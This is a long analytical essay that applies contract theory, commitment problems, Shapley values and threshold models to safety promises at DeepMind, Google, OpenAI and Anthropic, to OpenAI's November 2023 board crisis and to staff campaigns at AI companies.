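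Hart and John Moore extended the idea to groups of people in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They treated ownership as the power to stop people from using an asset. An employee whose skills are worth much more with the asset than without it has good reason to work on whatever its owner values. In an AI company the assets include the computing clusters and the unreleased models, so a safety researcher who knows those models well depends on the executives who control access to them.

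Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that people who can't describe future events may still foresee what each outcome would be worth to them, and could write a contract around those values. Real contracts rarely work this way. More often, the parties agree on who will decide the open questions. DeepMind's founders tried this with their 3-3-3 board, which would have moved some residual control rights from Google to independent directors.

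### Why the stronger side cannot bind itself

An owner may break a promise even when the contract has no gaps. James Fearon, a political scientist, studied a similar puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a state that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack anyway, because the rival cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining fails when power is about to shift so far and so fast that no believable offer can make up for it.

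Suppose that in every period the advocates and the owner divide something worth 1, such as influence over how the company uses its AI. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

The advocates are strong today and can act now, perhaps by resigning together or refusing to sell their company until they have a binding structure. Acting reduces their payoff by 1 but secures a permanent share of 0.5. That share is worth 5, so their net gain is 4.

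If the advocates hold back, their power fades, and from the next period on they can obtain only 0.1 per period. The owner may promise them more, but nothing will make it keep that promise once they are weak. The most it can credibly offer is everything in the current period, worth 1, followed by 0.1 in every later period. Those later shares are worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.9. The whole offer is worth 1.9, which is less than the advocates can get by acting.

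| Advocates' later share | Owner's best credible offer | Value of acting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4 | Advocates act |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4 | Advocates act |
| 0.33 | 4.0 | 4 | Advocates are indifferent |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 4 | A deal holds |

If the advocates' share will fall only to 0.4, the best offer is worth 4.6 and a deal holds. The owner would need to give up only 0.4 of the current period.

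The steep decline leaves both sides worse off than necessary. When the advocates act, they end with 4 and the owner with 5. A permanent share of 0.45 for the advocates would give them 4.5 and the owner 5.5. But once the advocates had become weak, the owner could cut their share to 0.1 and gain 0.35 in every later period, for a total of 3.5. Even an owner who makes the promise sincerely will face that temptation later, and so will any successor who never made it.

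The problem would be solved if the owner could give enough in advance. But it would have to give 3.1 at once to match the value of acting, and the current period contains only 1. A rich company can get around this limit with money, by paying several years' salary or funding a research institute up front, but it can't provide several years of oversight in advance because the models that need it don't exist yet.

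### Why advocates accept the promise anyway

Many advocates who face a steep decline in power settle for a promise, and they often accept much less than the full value of the current period. By this reasoning, they should never settle for a promise.

One reason is that acting may fail. If a mass resignation succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, it is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, less than the 1.9 on offer. The advocates should act only if they think their chance of success is above 58 percent. Those who act also give up their own jobs for a result that everyone shares.

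Impatient advocates also have reason to accept the promise. With a discount factor of 0.7, acting is worth 0.67 to them and the offer is worth 1.23. Advocates who think dangerous AI is close may therefore be sensible to take a board seat or some chips today, even if they expect to lose them later.

The most common reason is probably that advocates don't expect their power to decline. DeepMind's founders could reasonably have expected to become more powerful as their research succeeded. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine profile that revealed the founders' Ethics and Safety Review Agreement with Google, counted DeepMind's loyal staff and good publicity among Hassabis's sources of power. The founders did become more valuable to Google, but so did their technology, which gave Google more reason to keep control.

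Concern for its reputation can sometimes make a company keep a promise, because it may struggle to recruit researchers after breaking its word to an earlier group. In the example, the owner keeps its promise if it expects the damage to its reputation to exceed 3.5. Reputation has this effect only if outsiders can see the breach, which is difficult when the promise is secret or vague.

### Telling a broken promise from an honest revision

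Owners can fairly reply that rules fixed years ahead can forbid harmless uses and miss new dangers. A ban on all military use, read literally, would stop an army hospital from using AI to diagnose patients. A safety test designed for the models of 2023 may miss what is dangerous about the models of 2026. The theory of incomplete contracts supports the owners here. If nobody can foresee every case, some rules will turn out badly, and sensible people on both sides will want to change them.

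Lawyers distinguish between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Standards work better in unforeseen cases, but somebody has to decide what they require. A company that replaces a rule with a standard and then decides for itself what the standard requires has taken back a residual control right, even if it had good reasons for the change.

To judge whether an owner is changing a rule in good faith, it helps to ask whether the owner's reasons justify the whole change or only part of it, and whether the new wording could ever stop the owner from doing something it wants to do. Timing is weaker evidence. Dropping a rule just as it becomes inconvenient looks suspicious, but people also tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first have to follow it.

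| Promise | Who could enforce it | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bar on military use (2014) | The parties to an unpublished contract, and perhaps an ethics board | Google sold DeepMind's technology to armed forces | By 2024 |
| Google's limits on weapons and surveillance (2018) | Google | Google deleted both limits | February 2025 |
| A fifth of OpenAI's computing power for Superalignment (2023) | OpenAI | The team received far less, and OpenAI disbanded it | By May 2024 |
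| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust | Anthropic narrowed a security standard, then dropped the unconditional promise | May 2025 and February 2026 |

### DeepMind's bar on military use

Neither side has published the wording of the 2014 condition, and descriptions of it differ. TIME reported in 2024 that Google had promised nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or surveillance purposes. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a contract clause against military applications but does not mention surveillance. The difference matters because police who buy surveillance software are not military customers.

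It is also unclear who could have enforced the condition. Hodson's sources said that senior London barristers drew up the Review Agreement, and that it gave an Ethics Board solid legal backing to control DeepMind's "core AGI technology, whenever it may be created". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The board met only once, and one source said all three founders sat on it. Its authority over AGI does not clearly extend to a less capable system that an army wants to use today, and the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether AGI had arrived.

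DeepMind would also have had trouble enforcing a contract against Google, which owned the whole company and could replace its managers. The founders would have been better placed to do so if they had signed the contract in their own names, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

Google never announced an end to the condition. Perrigo writes that the protection disappeared over several corporate restructurings, one of which was the merger with Google Brain. Google also bundled DeepMind's technology into the cloud software it sells to governments, including Israel's defence ministry. A DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more", which fairly describes losing residual control rights.

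In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to cut off military users. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Google said its Israeli contract was for ordinary government computing, not weapons or intelligence work. Google's original promise, in 2014, limited what anyone could do with DeepMind's technology, but Ibrahim's assurance covered only what DeepMind itself would design or deploy. The terms of service were supposed to cover everything else, but Google workers told TIME that the company sees little of what governments do on its cloud, so it may be unable to tell when a customer breaks them.

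Hassabis rejects the idea that he gave up the condition for Google's computing power. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted, and that companies like his needed to work with governments. These are serious reasons for changing a promise made in 2014, but he gave them after the sales had begun, and there is no public sign that he and Google renegotiated the condition. The case fits the theory of incomplete contracts well. Google reorganised the company around the promise, and the people who had won it no longer controlled the decisions it was meant to govern.

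### Google's AI Principles

Google made its next promise publicly. In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Sundar Pichai published a set of AI Principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, among them weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, quotes Pichai calling the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

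Peter Asaro, an academic who had campaigned against Google's military work, immediately saw a gap in the company's principles. In Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, he calls the weapons pledge really strong but asks of the surveillance limit, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Countries disagree about acceptable surveillance, and the principles named no outside judge, so Google would decide what was acceptable. It could also change the principles whenever it liked.

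In February 2025 Google deleted both limits. The new text promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis wrote that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, says the company regularly reviews its policies and updates them when necessary.

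Hassabis gave fuller reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models were now available from many sources, including Chinese companies and open-source projects, and that Western democratic values were under threat. He argued that Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he trusted the company's committees and senior staff to judge difficult cases.

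The argument about availability has some force, mainly for general-purpose models. If an army can download a good model for free, Google achieves little by refusing to sell it a similar one. The argument is much weaker for systems Google would build specially for a military customer, because those would draw on skills that few other companies have.

Cyber and biological defence are also odd reasons for deleting the two limits, since the 2018 principles did not rule out military customers and Google could already do such work. Air defence is a better argument for revision. Software that helps a country shoot down bombers also helps to kill their crews, so the weapons limit arguably forbade it, though many people who oppose AI weapons would be glad for Ukraine to have such software. Google could have added an exception for defensive systems and kept the rest of the limit.

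Hassabis told Perrigo that the principles had not changed, because the benefits of any project must still substantially outweigh the risks. He is partly right, since the 2018 version already contained that test for technology that might cause harm. But it also ruled out certain uses regardless of the balance, and Google removed that part. Google applies the remaining test to itself, and it is hard to think of a profitable contract that the test would clearly forbid.

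This looks much more like a commitment problem than a repair. Google wrote the limits when it needed to calm its staff. By August 2024, three months after the DeepMind letter, signatories said they had received no meaningful response from their leaders, and six months later Google removed the limits. Staff received nothing in exchange. The world had also changed, and Hassabis may believe every reason he gave, but the theory applies even if the owner acts in good faith. Google has since signed its 2026 Pentagon contract, and DeepMind workers seeking union recognition have asked for the old limits back, as Fortune (2026) reports.

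### OpenAI's fifth

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". The figure made the promise sound more precise, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and the team apparently had no schedule to hold executives to.

On one reading, the promise was also smaller than it sounded. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent of the 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it would have eight times as much by the fourth year, and the team's allotment would be about 0.6 percent of the total. The promise should therefore have become easier to keep over time. The first year would have been the hardest, because chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them for the newly popular ChatGPT. OpenAI fell short that year.

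Power inside the company was shifting during the same months. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when it made the promise, and he lost his board seat after the failed attempt to oust Altman in November. The staff was also changing, though more slowly. OpenAI had hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT's launch, many from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had often come from AI research or safety (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). When Leike resigned, he said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

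The commitment problem explains the case well if the team's chip shortage worsened after November, as most of Kahn's sources said. If the team was short of chips from the start, the shortage can be explained without a shift in power.

This is hard to call an honest revision, because OpenAI never announced one. When it disbanded the team, it said it would spread the work across its research groups. That may have been a sensible way to organise safety research, but the company could have moved the promised chips along with the work or said publicly that 20 percent had been the wrong figure.

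### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and requires stronger protections at each higher level. The first version committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to meet their safety requirements. The company's board had to approve any changes after consulting the trust that appoints some of its directors, but the policy gave the trust no veto.

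Some of the revisions look like routine adjustments. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum gap between rounds of safety tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also admitted that it had completed one round a few days late, a lapse so small that an owner looking for an excuse to avoid testing would hardly have disclosed it. The longer interval addressed the problem Anthropic had described, and it still set a deadline that the company could miss.

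A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard is defensible, since stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping an outside thief. But a company that meets a requirement by first narrowing it gives outsiders little reason to trust the next one. Anthropic could have kept the old standard and either delayed the release or released the model while admitting that its security fell short.

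The largest revision came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports on its models. It also said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

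The argument that the original lines were badly drawn is strongest here. The 2023 policy was partly a bet that other companies would adopt similar rules and that governments would then make them compulsory. If a careful company pauses alone and a careless one overtakes it, the pause may make the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who had long promoted policies of this kind and worked on the new version, defended the revision publicly, so it was not simply executives overruling people who cared about safety. Anthropic also announced and explained the change. OpenAI never did that, and neither did Google with the 2014 condition.

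But Anthropic's founders had reason to expect competition. They had left OpenAI because they distrusted how it was building AI, and in 2023 they could have made the pause conditional on what other companies did. They chose a stronger promise and gained a reputation for it while it required little sacrifice. Keeping it would have required a large sacrifice just as models approached the danger thresholds.

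The balance of power around Anthropic had also changed. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, which was among its closest allies for most of its history. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees and a market value above $1 trillion, and some prominent safety researchers had openly broken with it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

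The February revision therefore fits both explanations. Anthropic's reasons are better than Google's and justify much of the change, and outsiders can use the risk reports to check its claims. But the part of the promise that might one day stop Anthropic from training a model now depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether it is ahead of its rivals and how serious the danger is.

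## Legal control without allies: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Unlike DeepMind's founders and OpenAI's safety team, OpenAI's directors could act without asking an owner, because no investor could outvote them. Four of them dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, but their decision lasted only until the following Tuesday night.

The best evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and Musk lost (KTVU, *Live updates*). It made public thousands of pages of messages and depositions, which are sworn interviews by lawyers before trial. Musk's side chose many of the exhibits, and several witnesses had money or a reputation at stake. The record is still much better than the anonymous reports of 2023, because it includes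 what people wrote to each other at the time.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. It argues that real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them terrible. A superior who has studied the projects picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she usually does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate recommends, so long as they want roughly the same things. If neither has studied the projects, they choose none of them.

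Suppose a board learns enough to judge for itself 20 percent of the time, and management does so 90 percent of the time. The board has formal authority in every case but makes the real choice in only 20 percent. Management makes it in 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), when it is informed and the board is not. In the other 8 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens. Subordinates with real authority show more initiative, but the superior loses control. More real authority shifts downwards when superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and a part-time board at a fast-growing company faces both.

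OpenAI's board was poorly informed about at least one important decision. Two of its directors, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, learned that the company had launched ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 of the court documents, McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner testified that she was used to the board not being very informed. Altman's defence was that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. That may explain why nobody told the two directors about the launch, but it meant they couldn't check the release's safety beforehand.

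A board needs less technical knowledge but more cooperation to dismiss a chief executive. Four directors' signatures were enough to end Altman's employment, but the board could not make anyone work for his successor.

### Measuring who is needed

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, measures how much a coalition needs each of its members. If the members join one at a time in a random order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival makes the group strong enough to get its way. A member's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal.

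Suppose OpenAI can run only if the board, the staff and the main investor all cooperate. The last of the three to join is pivotal, because the company can't run until then. Each is last in a third of the possible orders of joining, so each has a power of 1/3. The dismissed chief executive has no power by this measure, because the other three can run the company without him.

Now suppose the staff and the investor can also carry on with the chief executive, at OpenAI or at another company. A group succeeds if it contains the staff, the investor, and either the board or the chief executive. The four can join in 24 different orders. Here B is the board, C the chief executive, S the staff and I the investor:

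| Pivotal member | Orderings | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Board | SIBC, ISBC | 2 |
| Chief executive | SICB, ISCB | 2 |
| Staff | BISC, IBSC, CISB, ICSB, BCIS, BICS, CBIS, CIBS, IBCS, ICBS | 10 |
| Investor | BSIC, SBIC, CSIB, SCIB, BCSI, BSCI, CBSI, CSBI, SBCI, SCBI | 10 |

The board and the chief executive each have a power of 1/12, and the staff and the investor each have 5/12. The board has lost three quarters of its power, although its legal rights have not changed.

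A formula makes the count quicker for larger groups. If one of n members turns a particular losing group of k others into a winning one by joining it, this happens in k! × (n − k − 1)! of the n! orderings, where k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. The board does this only when it joins the staff and the investor, so its share of the orderings is 2! × 1! ÷ 4!, or 1/12 again.

In this calculation, the board and the chief executive are equally weak. It can explain why OpenAI's directors could not impose their decision, but not why Altman beat them, since the staff and the investor could have chosen either side. It also treats the staff as a single member with one opinion. Hundreds of people rarely agree that closely, though OpenAI's staff nearly did in November 2023.

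### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning. Three directors had left during 2023, leaving six: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sutskever testified that he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year, though many people in 2023 thought the decision was sudden. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*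 (2026).

Four votes out of six is the smallest possible majority, so the attempt would have failed if any one of the four directors had changed sides. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

He had some reason to worry. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from Toner's deposition, in which she said Altman had suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. She said D'Angelo's position broke none of the rules the directors had agreed on. The board had also considered appointing one of several AI safety researchers as a director, but Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and the directors were deadlocked.

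Early reports linked the dismissal to a supposed research breakthrough called Q*, but in her deposition McCauley agreed that six more ordinary incidents had contributed. Two were the delay in appointing a safety expert and the board's ignorance of ChatGPT's launch. Altman had told the directors that OpenAI's safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and had not told them about a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without a safety review. She said he had also misreported the legal department's advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and her own opinion on whether Toner should resign. None of the six incidents concerned a dangerous new system, but four bear directly on whether the board could oversee safety, and a fifth on who would sit on it.

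Toner told the jury that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman denied at the trial that he had tried to deceive the board. After his return, investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which does not imply that the directors had been wrong about his conduct. OpenAI never published a written report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators reached that conclusion.

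### From Friday to Tuesday

The public learned almost none of this at the time. The board announced that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Some of its best examples had come from Murati, whom it had just made interim chief executive, so publishing them would probably have exposed her as a source.

The board told Murati on Thursday night that it would fire Altman. On Friday she warned Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers. Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). By Friday night Brockman had resigned, along with the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of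 other researchers. Many other employees were telling Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

On Saturday, while the directors were still defending their decision, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues. Its lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares that employees would leave behind.

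The directors also looked for an ally. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner disputes his account of her part in the talks.

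A merger might have failed even if Anthropic had agreed to it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it received approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger. A Microsoft executive later testified that these rights covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so the company probably still held them in November 2023. Microsoft could not stop the directors from dismissing Altman, but it could probably have blocked a merger, which was their best alternative to taking him back.

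On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By then Murati had taken Altman's side. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours. Late on Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a research group at Microsoft.

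On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned. Murati's signature came first. Field counts more than 750 signers, while the usual figure at the time was 745 of 770 employees. Either way, about 97 percent of the staff signed.

Sutskever signed too, and said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). His testimony suggests that he had changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal rather than about Altman, as many readers had assumed. He said he switched because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*.

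Sutskever's reversal changed little legally. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority. But Sutskever had written the case against Altman and was now asking for him back, which made it much harder for anyone else to defend the firing.

### Why the directors gave in

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that even this would be consistent with the company's mission, which was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. In bargaining terms, she was saying that the directors' disagreement payoff, the value to them of reaching no deal, was higher than the executives assumed. A director might reasonably think that losing the company would serve the mission better than keeping one the board could not control.

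Microsoft's offer undermined that position. The directors could still close OpenAI, and its work might have slowed down if the staff had scattered. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft together, they would have continued the same research without a nonprofit board above them.

The offer was also a much better outside option than anything DeepMind's founders had, because OpenAI's staff could accept it without the board's consent. California voids nearly all noncompete clauses. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, except for any future AGI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes.

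Nadella testified that hiring the team was not his preferred result, but he thought the worst outcome was for them to go to a competitor. This probably made the offer more believable, since Microsoft would have lost a great deal by withdrawing it.

By Tuesday the parties were negotiating over who would sit on the next board. Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. One of them, Kevin Scott, answered "Strong strong no" to a candidate whom GeekWire later identified as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to candidates with ties to competitors, that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. The board did have the formal power to do so, but it would have been a considerable risk because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers every day.

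The directors' remaining 1/12 still mattered, because only they could legally appoint their successors. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman agreed to him anyway. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him for the board.

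Some of these concessions expired quickly. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended, after about four months away. Three new directors joined with him, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in November, according to GeekWire.

### Competing explanations

Nadella blamed the directors' incompetence. He told the jury that he could not get clear answers from them and that the whole affair was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Nadella was not neutral, but Sutskever partly agreed, testifying that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Sutskever had relied on Murati for claims he never checked. His memo named people the directors could question, but he didn't know whether anyone had questioned them. He had also expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

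That last mistake seems the most important. Sutskever had waited a year for enough votes on the board, but apparently nobody had counted support among the people who would have to accept the result.

Poor communication can't explain everything, though, because Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone and both still signed the letter. A full explanation might not have stopped other employees from signing either. But Sutskever changed sides only after colleagues had threatened to leave in large numbers. If the board had explained its decision on Friday, fewer people might have threatened to leave, giving him less reason to fear that the company would collapse.

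Loyalty to Altman was clearly real, since Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, even though 97 percent of employees signed it. Once most of an office has signed, anyone who refuses has to explain why to colleagues and perhaps to a returning boss, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter was also mainly a complaint about how the directors had acted, so someone could sign it without thinking that Altman had been honest.

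Staff also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their shares. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's figure of $25 billion averages more than $30 million per employee, though some held far more than others.

But an employee who cared only about money had no particular reason to prefer Altman on Friday afternoon. The shares would have been safest if everyone had accepted the new chief executive. Backing Altman made financial sense only once enough people seemed ready to leave with him. Money therefore probably did more to strengthen the revolt than to start it. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman while holding vested shares worth about $4 billion, according to figures in the court documents, and testified that he was not worried about losing them.

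The remaining explanation is that the board depended on its funder, because the nonprofit's directors had authority over a company they could not finance themselves. The day after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) wrote, "Looks like the money won". Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then, and its influence began long before the crisis. In notes from 2022, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told employees it needed to secure Microsoft's next investment.

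This dependence gave the rebelling staff a workable alternative to OpenAI. Without Microsoft's computers, licence and money, the 750 employees would have needed months to rebuild what they had. That does not mean Microsoft planned the result. It learned of the dismissal minutes in advance and spent the weekend reacting. It also had a reasonable complaint, since a company that has invested billions can expect some explanation when its main partner removes the chief executive.

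The revolt was therefore probably so fast and so large because the board had prepared badly, and so hard to resist because of Microsoft's position. A better-organised board might have kept more of the staff, but if it had still lost most of them, it would have faced the same bargain on Tuesday.

### What better preparation could have changed

Toner thinks Murati could have changed the outcome. Murati had told the board that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless it could make the decision to fire Altman look legitimate. Toner thinks Murati should have helped with that by telling the staff that her own concerns had contributed to the decision. Instead, Toner says, Murati waited to see which side would win and didn't realize that she could decide it.

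Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the Shapley value shows how much an ally like this can matter. Suppose the staff consist of a small group of senior leaders and everyone else, and nobody can run the company without both groups. If both will work with either the board or Altman, the board's power is only 3! × 1! ÷ 5!, or 1/20. If the leaders commit to working only with the board, Altman can no longer run anything. The board, the leaders, the other staff and the investor then each have 1/4 of the power, so the board and the leaders together hold half.

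This works only if Altman can't replace the leaders. Otherwise, the board would stay at 1/20 however firmly the leaders had promised. Murati alone was probably replaceable, especially with Pachocki already on Altman's side. The directors would also have needed several of the best researchers, or would have had to hope that Murati's example persuaded many others.

They could also have gone to Nadella earlier with their evidence. He might have warned Altman, but he might instead have stayed neutral. Neutrality would have helped the board less than one might expect, because other companies also wanted OpenAI's researchers. Murati was worried that weekend about losing them to Hassabis or Musk. If the staff could get money and computers from anyone, no single investor would be needed:

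| What is needed to run the company | Board | Chief executive | Staff | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, staff and investor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Staff, investor, and either board or chief executive | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Staff, and either board or chief executive | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the last row, the board has twice the power it had when it faced Microsoft and the staff together, but the staff still decide the outcome.

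All of this preparation would have conflicted with the directors' need for secrecy. Each researcher or investor they approached could have told Altman, and he needed to win over only one of the four directors to stop them. Writing a fuller statement and finding a permanent successor would have been less risky, though the search might also have leaked. Preparation in November could not have undone Microsoft's licence or given the nonprofit its own computers. OpenAI had agreed to those terms in its investment deals between 2019 and 2023, when the board might still have refused them or asked for protection.

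The directors could also have used their majority to appoint new directors and order an investigation while Altman stayed in his job, neither of which depended on the staff's cooperation. By November they had four votes, apparently enough to do both and end the deadlock over appointments. Two more independent directors would have given them six votes out of eight, so they could have lost Sutskever and kept their majority. Altman would have known that the board was turning against him, and he might have organised the staff anyway. But employees would have found it harder to threaten a mass resignation over two appointments and an inquiry than over the loss of their chief executive.

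## Staff campaigns: how many people must be ready to leave

OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. Safety advocates can rarely count on that much support, but they have sometimes won with far less. In 2018 a protest by about 5 percent of Google's workforce led the company to give up a military contract. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees failed to stop another one. At OpenAI that year, a smaller group complained about the company president's political donations, and he dropped a planned gift of $25 million.

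### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two groups with almost identical views can behave in opposite ways. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes.

Suppose 100 researchers are considering resigning in protest, and each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must resign before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with a threshold of 0 resigns first, which prompts the researcher with a threshold of 1 to resign, and so on until all 100 have left. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would resign, because nobody else would leave after a single departure. A newspaper would probably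 report a staff revolt in the first case and one unhappy employee in the second, even though 99 of the 100 researchers have the same thresholds in both.

To find where a movement will stop in any group, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people have acted, F(x) people are willing to act, so the movement grows until F(x) = x. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people acted, but just above that value nearly everyone did.

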